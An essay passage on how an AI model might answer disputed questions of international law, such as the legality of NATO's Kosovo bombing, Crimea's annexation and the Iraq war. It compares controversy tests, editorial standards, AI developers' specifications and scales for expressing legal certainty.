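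"Legitimate" is an ambiguous word, however. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos consider it legally irrelevant and ask who should define it, and Koh would rather reform the law than settle for the formula. An assistant that quotes the Commission should explain that "legitimate" does not mean "legal" here. In its own answers, it can use plainer terms, such as "morally right" or "widely supported".

Doubt about the law can also disappear when one writer summarizes another. The British parliamentary committee found the campaign "of dubious legality" but morally justified. Littman, a barrister who thought the bombing plainly unlawful, reported this finding as "illegal but 'moral'".

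Rogers complains that debates on humanitarian intervention mix ethics, politics and law, and divides the lawyers into six groups. These groups disagree much less if one asks only whether the law already allows such interventions. The first says no. The second says not yet, but perhaps one day. The third wants to amend the Charter because it accepts that the Charter gives no such right now. The fourth thinks a right is "emerging" but has not said that it exists. The fifth observes that governments might not condemn an intervention that saves many lives, which is a point about politics. Only the sixth clearly says that the right already exists.

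### The Dutch government's two questions

In April 2019 the Dutch foreign minister, Stef Blok, appointed a group of ten experts to advise on two questions that are easy to confuse. They were asked whether the Netherlands should politically support other states' use of force that has no legal basis, and whether it should try to get humanitarian intervention accepted as a new legal ground for force.

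The questions arose from the 2018 strikes on Syria. The Dutch government had expressed "understanding" for them, but NATO's joint statement gave them "full support". The Netherlands voted for the statement out of solidarity and was the only member to explain its reservations. An official inquiry had found in 2010 that the invasion of Iraq lacked an adequate legal basis, and the government had then confirmed that it needed such a basis even to support a war politically.

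The group's report, *Humanitarian Intervention and Political Support for Interstate Use of Force* (2019), addressed the question about a new legal ground first because the answer affected the other question. It found no firmly accepted exception to the ban on force beyond the two in the Charter. A minority thought that using force to defend civilians against an extremely serious attack, as a last resort and under strict conditions, could no longer be called "manifestly unlawful", which is a weaker claim than calling it lawful.

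The great majority advised against seeking a new exception at that time. They thought it unlikely to win broad support and expected states to use even a narrow exception for unintended purposes. They also stressed the importance of the general ban and warned that interventions can do unforeseen harm. The group suggested informal talks with allies and other interested countries about humanitarian emergencies. The minority wanted those talks to explore when force without the Council's approval might not be unlawful. One possible condition was that the force be likely to prevent or strictly limit civilian casualties.

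The Expert Group advised caution about political support for an illegal operation but did not rule it out. A state that sends troops, arms or logistical help shares legal responsibility, but one that merely speaks in favour of the operation afterwards does not. Even so, such statements can weaken the law, and other states may assume that the speaker accepts the legal argument. The group thought a government might still have compelling reasons to support an operation it considered illegal, such as one responding to chemical attacks that directly endangered civilians, but that it should then choose its words carefully.

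The Dutch government could therefore support an illegal operation in an extreme case while opposing a rule that would make such operations legal, which would look contradictory to anyone who treated the two questions as one. The group's report is useful as an example of how separate questions can get separate answers, but not as a measure of world opinion. Its members all came from European institutions or had served in the Dutch diplomatic service, and one of them was Kress, whose work already appears several times here.

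The group also discussed forecasts separately. It warned that an intervention may fail because leaders focus on its legal and moral justification and give too little thought to whether it will work. It considered the interventions in Sierra Leone in 2000 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2002 largely successful. The 2011 intervention in Libya, by contrast, brought down the government, and no stabilization operation followed.

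### When a legal test includes a moral judgement

One objection to this procedure is that law and morality cannot be separated when the legal test is whether force was necessary and proportionate. Weighing the people the bombing killed against the people it was meant to save looks like a moral judgement. NATO aircraft bombed from 15,000 feet, under a policy of avoiding casualties among their own crews. Brownlie and others argued that a campaign using methods like this could not count as humanitarian, and it is hard to say whether that argument is legal or moral.

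Greenwood's broader objection is that both law and morality suffer if international law forbids what everyone thinks is right. International law has few means of enforcement, so it depends on people seeing it as legitimate. He thinks the law should allow force when it is morally right to use it to prevent a catastrophe.

The procedure separates questions, and the same consideration can bear on more than one of them. A legal test limits what a lawyer may weigh. The British conditions required force to be the least that would relieve the distress in Kosovo, but they did not cover the risk that bypassing the Security Council would encourage worse governments to do the same. Someone could therefore think that the campaign met the conditions and was still wrong because of the example it set.

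Greenwood's broader argument is about what the law should be, and it can be challenged even on those terms. The German lawyer Bruno Simma accepted that states might sometimes have to act illegally as a last resort, but he did not want such exceptions to become general policy.

The reply does not remove the overlap completely. Lawyers can say which harms the proportionality test compares, but they have no special authority on how many deaths are too many. An assistant should say where the legal test calls for such a value judgement, and should not present a lawyer's answer as a technical finding. This matters most in cases of self-defence, where both sides accept the tests of necessity and proportionality. It matters less in the case of Kosovo, because lawyers who reject a right of humanitarian intervention do not need to ask whether NATO exercised it proportionately.

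### How answers go wrong

An assistant may present a moral judgment as a legal one, as in "NATO had the right to act, because it could not stand by during ethnic cleansing." NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, spoke in 1999 of a "moral duty" to intervene. But as Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out, a state's motives, even when stated publicly, are not a legal justification.

The opposite mistake is to offer a legal verdict as the whole answer. If a user asks whether NATO did the right thing, replying "No, because the Security Council had not authorized it" addresses only whether NATO acted legally. It also implies that an illegal act must be wrong, a view that the Commission, Cassese and Guicherd all rejected in this case.

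A third kind of answer is that Kosovo is "complicated", followed by a list of considerations on both sides. The user cannot tell from this which parts of the question are known. It is hard to establish what Yugoslav forces would have done without the bombing, but the Council did not authorize the campaign, and no NATO state claimed to be acting in self-defence.

A short answer can avoid all three mistakes: "The Security Council had not authorized the bombing, and most international lawyers think it was illegal. Britain and some scholars argued that customary law allowed it as a last resort to prevent a catastrophe. Some of those who thought it illegal, including an independent commission in 2000, still considered it defensible. Whether you agree with them depends partly on what you think would have happened without the bombing and partly on how much weight you give the rule NATO broke."

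## When to give a verdict and when to set out the positions

In the short answer about Kosovo, the assistant stated one point as fact, reported another as the view of most lawyers, and left the moral question to the user. It could instead have declared the bombing illegal in its own voice, or given Britain's argument as much space as the case against it. An assistant gives a verdict when it commits to one answer, and sets out the positions when it describes the main views and the reasons for them without choosing one. Teachers face the same decision when a class discusses evolution or abortion, and philosophers of education have proposed rival tests for making it.

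### Three tests for an open question

Michael Hand's 2008 article *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* defends the *epistemic criterion*, under which a question is open if people can reasonably hold contrary views on it. If the arguments on one side are decisive, teachers should teach that side as correct, however many parents reject it. Hand argues that education should teach children to base their beliefs on evidence and argument, and that presenting a settled question as open teaches them the opposite. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys the objections to the article and still defends the test.

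Under the behavioural test, a question is open whenever people actually disagree about it. The test is easy to apply, because a poll can measure disagreement, and it has democratic appeal, since people who disagree have to live under the same laws. But it treats any question as open if enough people are misinformed about it. By this test, newspapers in the 1990s were right to balance their stories about the causes of global warming, because much of the public was unsure.

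Emily Robertson, another philosopher of education, avoids that result by asking who disagrees. As the U.S. Intellectual History Blog explains, Robertson distinguishes disputes that set experts against a large part of the public from disputes only among experts. A dispute is most controversial when it also persists, stirs strong feelings and concerns public affairs.

Under the third test, which relies on public values, a question is closed if the basic values of a liberal democracy, such as the equal freedom of its citizens, already answer it, and open otherwise. Supporters want public schools to teach only what citizens can accept despite their different religions and philosophies. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) rejects the attempt to confine the epistemic criterion to what "politically reasonable" citizens would accept. He argues that the reasons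 for this restriction support using the criterion without it, and that the restricted view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them.

Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's main arguments and defends the criterion only for "momentous propositions", meaning claims that it matters for people to get right. Teachers choose what to raise in class, so they can use this limit to decide where to spend the time. An assistant's users mostly choose the topic, so for an assistant the limit is more useful in deciding when to correct a mistake that the user did not ask about.

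### Annexation and intervention under each test

Three questions about the use of force show where the tests diverge.

| Question | Can informed people reasonably disagree? | Do people in fact disagree? | Do liberal-democratic values settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a state annex its neighbour by force? | No | Rarely about the rule, often about a particular case | Yes, against annexation |
| Is humanitarian intervention lawful without the Security Council's approval? | Probably, though the case against is stronger | Governments and lawyers do, unevenly | No, because they do not show what states have accepted as law |
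| Should it be lawful? | Yes | Yes | No, because they support both sides |

The general question about annexation is closed on every test, but the behavioural test becomes unreliable once a country is named. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Polls in Russia since 2014 have found that more than four in five people support the annexation of Crimea. The verdict therefore depends on whether one counts governments or Russians, and an assistant that followed local opinion would give opposite answers in Moscow and Warsaw.

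The same epistemic test applies across borders. Russia's defenders argue their case without challenging the rule that annexing a neighbour is illegal. In 2014 Anatoly Kapustin, president of the Russian Association of International Law, wrote that Crimea had exercised a right of self-determination and then joined Russia. He was denying that an annexation had taken place.

The epistemic test is harder to apply to the question of whether humanitarian intervention is lawful. Greenwood and Koh know the record and give reasons, so it would be odd to call them unreasonable. But a strict lawyer could reply that an exception to the ban on force needs general acceptance, that this one plainly lacks it, and that anyone who says the right exists today is contradicting the evidence. The result depends on how bad an argument must be to count as contrary to reason, which the test does not specify.

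If the question passes the epistemic test as open, a teacher who presented both views impartially would create false balance, because most states and scholars are on one side. The test gives only a yes or a no, while opinion on a partly settled question can be lopsided without being unanimous. An assistant therefore needs a second step. It can use the test to decide whether to include a view as a serious one, and then use the division of qualified opinion to decide how much weight to give it.

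The public-values test cannot show whether states have accepted a right of humanitarian intervention, though respect for human life may be a reason for wanting one. The test does bear on whether the right should exist, but it leaves that question open because protecting people from slaughter and holding powerful states to common rules are both liberal values. The other tests also leave it open. Koh and the majority of the Dutch expert group disagree partly about values and partly about how governments would use such a right.

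Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions and takes a pragmatic view instead. The three questions give that view some support, since no single test handles all of them well. An assistant's situation also differs from a teacher's. A teacher's verdict can be an imposition because pupils have to attend, most are children, and they hear the same teacher all year. Most of an assistant's users are adults who asked for the answer, but no one else is there to contradict the assistant.

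### The BBC and Wikipedia

Broadcasters and encyclopedias have to make these decisions for audiences that disagree. The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and what the audience is likely to expect. Under the guidelines, this does not require equal time for every view, or neutrality about basic democratic principles such as the rule of law. To decide whether a subject is controversial, editors consider how much public and political argument there is about it, which is the behavioural test, and whether it is a matter of fact or of opinion, which is close to the epistemic test.

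Those considerations can conflict. In 2017 the former British chancellor Nigel Lawson falsely said on the BBC's *Today* programme that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. In 2018 the regulator Ofcom found that the BBC had broken broadcasting rules by leaving the claim unchallenged, not by inviting Lawson. Later that year the BBC told its staff that they did not need to include climate change deniers for balance.

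BBC journalists may give professional judgements based on evidence, but audiences should not be able to tell what the journalists personally think about public policy. This division works for humanitarian intervention. A correspondent could say that most international lawyers consider an unauthorized intervention illegal, but should not say on air that the law ought to change.

Wikipedia asks its editors to represent every significant view found in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources rather than among editors or the general public. Under a rule of thumb from Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, a majority view should be easy to support from standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters who are easy to name. The view of an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about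 that view.

Greenwood, Koh and the British government easily qualify as a significant minority. The defenders of Crimea's annexation might qualify too, since Kapustin is a prominent supporter who is easy to name. This is a problem because a list of names doesn't show whether the people on it reached their view independently of their government. Editors can address it by asking how much support the view has outside Russia.

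Giving each view space in proportion to its support also has a limit. Koehler's readers misjudged the experts even when they could see the full count, and in Schmid's experiments, inviting more advocates did not protect viewers from a denier. An assistant that gives Koh one sentence and his opponents five meets Wikipedia's standard, but it still needs to say outright which view has more support.

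### Where the Model Spec puts a disputed point of law

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets different defaults for factual questions, personal preferences and moral questions. For a clear factual question, the model should state the facts and the evidence. For a moral question, it should generally explain the relevant context and the reasons behind different views instead of claiming there is one correct answer. Where there are several views, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and support.

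A disputed point of law, such as whether humanitarian intervention is lawful, fits none of the three categories. It is better read as a factual question with a disputed answer, so the rule about proportion applies. An assistant that treats it as a clear factual question will answer "no" and leave out the dispute, which is false certainty. If the assistant treats it as a moral question, it will create false balance by setting out both sides without saying which has more support. Whether the law should change is a moral and political question, so the defaults for those questions apply.

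One of OpenAI's examples supports this division, since it lets the model report a legal conflict but not suggest a reform unprompted. A user asks what a jirga is (a traditional council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan). The approved answer says that, according to critics, some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards, but that many communities still value these councils. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them.

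The same document tells the model to answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective", which is close to Hand's criterion. Its examples are easy, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. That may be harmless in a debate about pineapple on pizza, but in one about humanitarian intervention it would suggest that both sides are equally likely to be right, when most states and scholars are on one side.

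OpenAI replaced that version several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company has reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that objectivity is still the default. In the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 林 (2026) adds that the model should not adopt a viewpoint because it guesses the user would like it. The model should therefore give the same account of the law to a user who sounds like a peace activist as to one who sounds like a general.

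OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an earlier revision, from August, that may matter as much for legal questions because it clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks "Why did Russia want to condemn NATO's lawful bombing of Yugoslavia?" has assumed that the bombing was lawful, which is the main point in dispute, and an assistant that explains only Russia's motives has accepted that assumption.

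In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give neither a model nor a reader guidance on difficult cases. That criticism also applies to the earlier examples about tall people and coins. A worked example on a legal question would show more clearly what "objective" means when experts lean one way but have not agreed.

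### Anthropic's rule and the question of whose consensus counts

Claude's constitution asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It also asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. That phrase doesn't mention legal consensus or specify whose agreement is needed.

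OpenAI's formula about acceptance and support has the same gap. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first draft from 2024, objected that popular opinion seemed to determine both how much attention a view got and what counted as true. Wikipedia avoids this problem by telling editors to look for support in reliable sources.

Whose agreement an assistant relies on should depend on the kind of question. For a factual question, such as how many people had fled Kosovo by September 1998, it should look for agreement among people who have examined the evidence. For a question about customary law, it should look for agreement among states, using scholars as a guide to what states accept. If states and scholars seem to differ, the assistant should report both views instead of choosing the one that gives the neater answer.

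Moral questions have no equivalent group of experts. An assistant can treat a moral claim as settled for everyone only when agreement is very broad, spanning countries and traditions that differ about much else. A national majority is not enough, because an assistant with users in nearly every country would have to choose which nation's majority to follow. People across these countries and traditions agree that massacring civilians is wrong, but they disagree about whether other states should bomb to stop a massacre.

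Moral consensus has often been wrong, so an assistant shouldn't treat it as proof. In 1750 an assistant that followed it would have presented slavery as acceptable, or at best as an open question. An assistant should be free to explain the arguments of a small moral minority, and to say that a widely held position rests on weak reasons. But a developer that lets its model overrule the consensus has to trust the model's moral judgement. Although this freedom would have helped in 1750, it could also let a model with mistaken values spread them.

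The two companies deal with that risk in different ways. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Askell and colleagues say that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can lead to bad results in situations their writers did not foresee. A rule such as "always set out both sides of a legal dispute" would be easy to check and would work well for strikes on armed groups in weak states, but it would fail for Crimea.

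### What the American government requires

The United States has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

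The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Their contracts for language models must require compliance with the principles. Suppliers have to provide basic documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, such as how a company trained its model or tested it for bias.

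Defenders see this as an ordinary condition set by a customer. The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Associated Press that the order does not prohibit any ideological agenda and only requires companies to disclose deliberate steering. He called this "pretty light touch".

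Critics see the condition as pressure. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, told the same agency that the government was using contracts as leverage, which gave companies a strong reason to censor themselves. Companies that want federal business might not keep a separate model for everyone else. Critics also point out that the order opposes ideology but names only one side's ideas as examples, including "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias", which researchers study as factual questions.

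Both readings are partly right. The disclosure rules are mild as written, but a supplier that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its system, and the order gives no test for telling an ideological judgement from an unwelcome fact. Still, the government and the companies can be close on easy cases. For example, the order criticises a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and the Model Spec of October 2025 includes almost the same question, with a plain "Yes" as the approved answer.

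Territorial disputes would be a harder test. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously declared that Israel's extension of its law to the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria, was null and void. The United States recognized Israeli sovereignty there in 2019, and almost no other government has followed. A truthful model used by the State Department would have to say that nearly every other country considers the US position legally wrong. The order doesn't forbid this, but the critics worry that a nervous supplier would train its model to say instead that "views differ".

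### The case for holding back

The most familiar argument for an assistant keeping its verdict to itself is that a single model can sway opinion on a large scale. Law adds a further risk, because government lawyers can use the same assistant to draft their statements. If many of them received the same verdict on humanitarian intervention, their governments' positions could converge because of the assistant rather than because of what the governments had accepted, and customary law depends on that acceptance.

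Another argument, based on autonomy, is that citizens are responsible for deciding for themselves whether to support a war, and a person who simply adopts a machine's conclusion has not done so. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant, who helps people make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. The October 2026 version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns that a model which privately decides what people "really" want would be substituting its judgement for theirs.

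A more practical reason to withhold a verdict is to keep people's trust. People on both sides of a war may need the same assistant to get medical advice or find out where the shelters are. If it tells people on one side that their cause is unjust, they may stop believing it about other things. Judges and civil servants keep quiet about their politics for much the same reason.

These arguments are strong when the question depends on values, but they don't justify withholding what experts think. Readers who learn that most states reject a right of humanitarian intervention can better decide whether they agree. The argument from scale also counts against evasion. A user who knows the law will notice when an assistant calls the seizure of Crimea "contested" and may reasonably trust it less.

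An assistant also influences readers when it withholds its opinion, because it still chooses which facts to include and which argument to put first. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* questions whether a model can separate "important context" from controversy, as an earlier version of the Spec seemed to assume it could. An account of Kosovo that begins with the massacre at Račak reads differently from one that begins with the UN Charter, even if both contain the same facts.

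Companies also have their own reasons for reticence. One goal of the October 2025 Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", and Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect concerns about commercial viability and reputation. A cautious answer about a war may therefore serve the company more than the user. This doesn't refute the arguments from scale or autonomy, but it is a reason to check that they apply to the question.

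### The case for answering

People usually ask these questions because they need an answer. An editor deciding tonight whether a headline can call an air strike "illegal" gets little help from a survey of perspectives. Askell and colleagues describe a friend with a lawyer's knowledge who speaks frankly about the user's situation instead of giving cautious advice out of fear of liability. They reject help that hedges everything and say failing to help is never automatically safe.

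Honesty supports this too. Under OpenAI's October 2025 document, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. An answer that deliberately presented a false balance on humanitarian intervention would meet that description, even if every sentence in it were true.

Evasion also has political effects. The same document tells the model not to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, on the grounds that refusing to discuss it is "itself a form of agenda" that supports the status quo. If an assistant won't say whether an invasion was illegal, the invader benefits, because a government with a weak legal case often only needs people to be unsure.

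Askell and colleagues think that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change how it behaves more widely, which is another reason for caution about blanket reticence. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, which could teach a model to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. A rule never to take a position on war might have the same effect. But rewarding firm verdicts might also teach a model to sound certain when it isn't.

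The comparison with a knowledgeable friend also has weaknesses. A human lawyer can ask about the client's situation, remembers last year's advice and may have to answer for a mistake. Users of an assistant often cannot tell whether "this was illegal" is a court's ruling, the view of most scholars or the model's own inference. It is therefore safest for an assistant to give the source of its verdict. If it says "Most international lawyers consider it illegal", it makes a claim that the user can check, and the editor still knows what to do about the headline.

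The arguments for giving a verdict and for setting out the positions can be reconciled more easily because they are strongest on different questions. Usefulness and honesty favor a verdict, and they count most where evidence can answer the question, as it largely can on what the law is. Scale and autonomy favor setting out the positions, and they count most where the answer depends on how someone ranks lives against rules. When a user asks directly whether humanitarian intervention should be legal, the assistant can offer an opinion as its own if its developer's rules allow one, together with the best reason for rejecting it. Otherwise, it can say that it is declining to give a view, which is more honest than pretending that the arguments are exactly balanced.

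### From the state of opinion to the form of the answer

A question may need more than one row of this table, since its legal, factual and moral parts can differ in how settled they are. The table applies once the assistant has checked the question for a false premise.

| State of opinion | Form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone qualified agrees | Give the verdict first. Mention dissent only if the user asks or is likely to meet it | May a state annex its neighbour by force? |
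| Experts agree but much of the public does not | Give the experts' verdict and explain the evidence, including what the common doubt gets wrong | Do vaccines cause autism? |
| A clear majority faces a serious minority | Give the majority's answer as the better-supported one, then say who disagrees and why | Is humanitarian intervention lawful without the Council's approval? |
| The rule is agreed but its limits are disputed | State the agreed part as settled, then set out the dispute about the limits | May a state strike before an attack has begun? |
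| Qualified opinion is split | Set out the positions and what divides them, without a verdict | May a state strike an armed group in a country too weak to stop it? |
| Scholars and governments seem to differ | Report each group separately, and say whether the governments were making a legal claim | Were the 2017 strikes on Syria lawful? |
| The law is clear enough but the facts are not | Give a conditional verdict, and name the fact that would decide it | Did the government consent to last night's air strike? |
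| The answer depends on values | Give the facts and the best reasons on each side. Offer a view only on request, and label it as one | Should humanitarian intervention be lawful? |

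## Putting the degree of certainty into words

In March 2003, Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that there was a "reasonable case" that invading Iraq would be legal, but that a court might well reject it. Ten days later, and only days before Britain joined the invasion, he told Parliament that authority to use force "exists", without mentioning any doubts. An assistant can make the same mistake when it shortens a careful assessment, because words that express doubt are the easiest to cut.

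Goldsmith's case relied on the Security Council's 1990 authorization of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and British government lawyers held that a serious enough breach could revive that authorization. In resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, the Council declared Iraq in breach, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, and provided for a meeting to "consider" any further failure. The question was whether the Council also had to make a new decision before anyone attacked.

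In his advice of 7 March 2003, Attorney-General Goldsmith set out the arguments for and against needing a new Security Council decision before going to war. France and Russia had proposed wording that required one, and the final text left it out, which suggested that none was needed. But if none was needed, the Council's meeting would be a formality, and a war could go ahead even if nearly every member opposed it. The American government assured him that the French had understood what they were voting for, but he had "very little hard evidence" of this. The table compares his advice with the parliamentary answer of 17 March 2003 in Hansard, the official record.

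| Point | Advice to Blair, 7 March | Answer to Parliament, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Can a breach revive the 1990 authorization? | Yes, but the argument is "controversial" and few academics accept it | Yes |
| Did the Council have to decide again? | The wording "leaves the position unclear" | No, because the resolution would have said so |
| Had Iraq failed to take its final opportunity? | Blair needed "hard evidence" and should consider it "extremely carefully" | "It is plain" that it had |
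| Would a court agree? | It might well not | Not mentioned |
| What was the safest course? | A further resolution | Not mentioned |

### From "reasonable case" to "settled"

Goldsmith's advice became more certain in stages. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, the head of the armed forces and a senior lawyer acting for the civil service asked him, after he had given his advice, for a plain answer on whether the war would be lawful. By 13 March he had concluded that the "better view" was that it would be. When the inquiry asked how the case had become stronger, he said he had answered a different question and had not relied on a new legal argument. He also thought in hindsight that he had been too cautious on 7 March.

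That explanation is plausible. A lawyer who gives an argument a 55% chance of success can truthfully call it both a reasonable case and the better view. Soldiers who might face prosecution also had good reason to want more than a "reasonable case".

The next stage is harder to defend. Over the following weekend a team of lawyers drafted the answer for Parliament. One of them, Sir Michael Wood of the Foreign Office, told the inquiry that they were by then in "advocacy mode". They left out even the phrase "better view", from which Parliament could at least have inferred that there was another view. On 17 March Baroness Symons, the minister who had described the law more cautiously before the Kosovo campaign, told the House of Lords that the legality of the government's position was "indeed settled". No court had ruled in the meantime, and the Security Council had made no new decision.

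The Cabinet received the parliamentary answer the same day, without the advice of 7 March. The inquiry concluded that ministers were not misled but should have known about the legal uncertainties before confirming a decision this serious. None of the ministers who had read the earlier advice asked why Goldsmith's view had changed.

The inquiry also criticised the factual part of the case. Goldsmith had written that the weapons inspectors' views would be highly significant. But when his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, Blair's office replied that this was his "unequivocal view" and did not mention the inspectors. The inquiry could not establish what Blair had based this view on.

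In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), the chairman of the Iraq Inquiry called the circumstances in which the British government decided it had a legal basis for war "far from satisfactory". He gave no opinion on whether the war was legal, because only a recognized court could resolve that.

In Hansard for 6 November 2003, Goldsmith defended the parliamentary answer as a summary of his view that was consistent with his detailed advice. A government statement in Hansard for 24 March 2005 called it his "genuinely and independently-held view". In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair accepted that it would have been better to give the Cabinet the full advice. He also pointed out that the inquiry did not dispute Goldsmith's legal judgement, but this proves little because the inquiry had declined to judge the question.

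Goldsmith had room for his doubts in his parliamentary answer, though nobody expects such an answer to reproduce 36 paragraphs of legal advice. He could have said, in fewer words than he used, "In my view, earlier resolutions authorize this action. Many lawyers disagree, a court might too, and the argument depends on strong evidence that Iraq has not complied."

In his advice on Iraq, Goldsmith also mentioned that previous Attorneys General had thought the legality of the Kosovo campaign "no more than reasonably arguable", although the defence secretary had expressed no doubt in public. An assistant that finds only a government's public statement should report it as the government's position, since the private advice behind it may be much less certain.

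### What tax lawyers mean by "should"

American tax lawyers have to be more precise, because their clients may pay a penalty for taking a position that proves too weak. Their formal opinions use set phrases to show how likely the position is to survive a challenge. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, says that practitioners do not treat these phrases as interchangeable.

| Phrase | Meaning | Chance of success, according to practitioners |
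|---|---|---|
| Will | No material risk of being wrong | Nearly certain |
| Should | Fairly high confidence, with a real risk of being wrong | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Better than even | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | The supporting sources are substantial compared with the opposing ones | About 40%, sometimes more |
| Reasonable basis | More than merely arguable | From about 10% to one in three |

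Of these phrases, only "more likely than not" has an official number. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* (2026) confirms that "substantial authority" still has none. Practitioners disagree about the lower levels. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives a position with a reasonable basis a 10% to 20% chance. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts it at 20% or 25%, but the firm's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* puts it at about one in three. For substantial authority, Frost Brown Todd's *a taxpayers consumer guide to substantial authority tax opinions* suggests at least 40% and often more than 50%.

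Despite these disagreements, the scale helps explain what happened over Iraq. "Better view" corresponds to "more likely than not", while "reasonable case" could fit any of the three lowest levels. Tax lawyers call a position reasonable when they expect it to lose, but most people who hear that a government has a reasonable case for war would not guess this. An assistant should avoid using the word in this sense, or add that the argument would probably fail.

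"Substantial authority" is more useful for public questions of law. The regulation in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax* allows more than one position on the same question to have substantial authority. The term therefore describes the dispute about striking an armed group in a weak state better than "unclear", which could also mean that neither side has much support. The regulation also doesn't count legal treatises or professional opinions as authority, although the sources behind them may count. Scholars' writings have a similar secondary role in international law.

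Rothman describes two problems that an assistant will also meet. The first is that the most likely answer may still be probably wrong. If a transaction could have three legal classifications, with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, a lawyer cannot call the third "more likely than not". Similarly, an assistant that calls one of three readings of a Security Council resolution "the best reading" should say if it means only that the other two are worse. The second problem is that some questions are too close to call. Some practitioners believe that a lawyer can always choose a side, because one answer must be at least slightly more probable. Rothman thinks that the available sources sometimes give no basis for choosing, and an assistant should be free to say so too.

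The scale has limits outside tax law. It predicts what a court would decide, but courts rarely rule on the use of force, so there are hardly any rulings to check an estimate like "60% likely to be lawful" against. It also measures whether a client's position is strong enough to use, while the public usually wants to know which position is right.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change separates how probable something is from how good the evidence for it is. Its guidance for authors (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) ties each likelihood term to a range of probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. "Unlikely" means no more than 33%, and "very unlikely" no more than 10%.

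The other scale runs from very low to very high confidence and has no percentages. Authors choose a level by considering how much good evidence there is, how consistent it is, and how far experts agree. When a finding is firm enough, they can state it as fact without using a term from either scale. In 2021, for example, the panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

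This separation would help with legal questions. A few hours after an air strike, someone might ask whether it was lawful. If early reports suggest that the territorial government did not consent, an assistant could say, "It was probably unlawful, but this is a low-confidence judgement because we have only one side's account." If it said only "possibly unlawful", the user could not tell whether the law was unclear or the facts were missing. The assistant could be much more confident that most governments reject humanitarian intervention without the Council's approval, because that judgement relies on decades of public statements.

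The likelihood ranges are harder to adopt because they work best for things that someone will eventually measure, such as sea level in 2050. An assistant that says humanitarian intervention is "90% likely to be illegal" could mean that a court would probably say so, that 90% of lawyers say so, or that the assistant is quite sure. Unless the number has a clear meaning, the assistant should give a count, such as how many governments have rejected a right of humanitarian intervention, or say "most".

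### How readers interpret the words

People often disagree about how much certainty a phrase expresses, even when they agreed to use it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled a 1951 report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

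Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the climate panel's terms for probability in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Many answers fell outside the panel's ranges, even when people could look at the table that defined the terms. Answers were closer to those ranges when the range appeared in the sentence itself.

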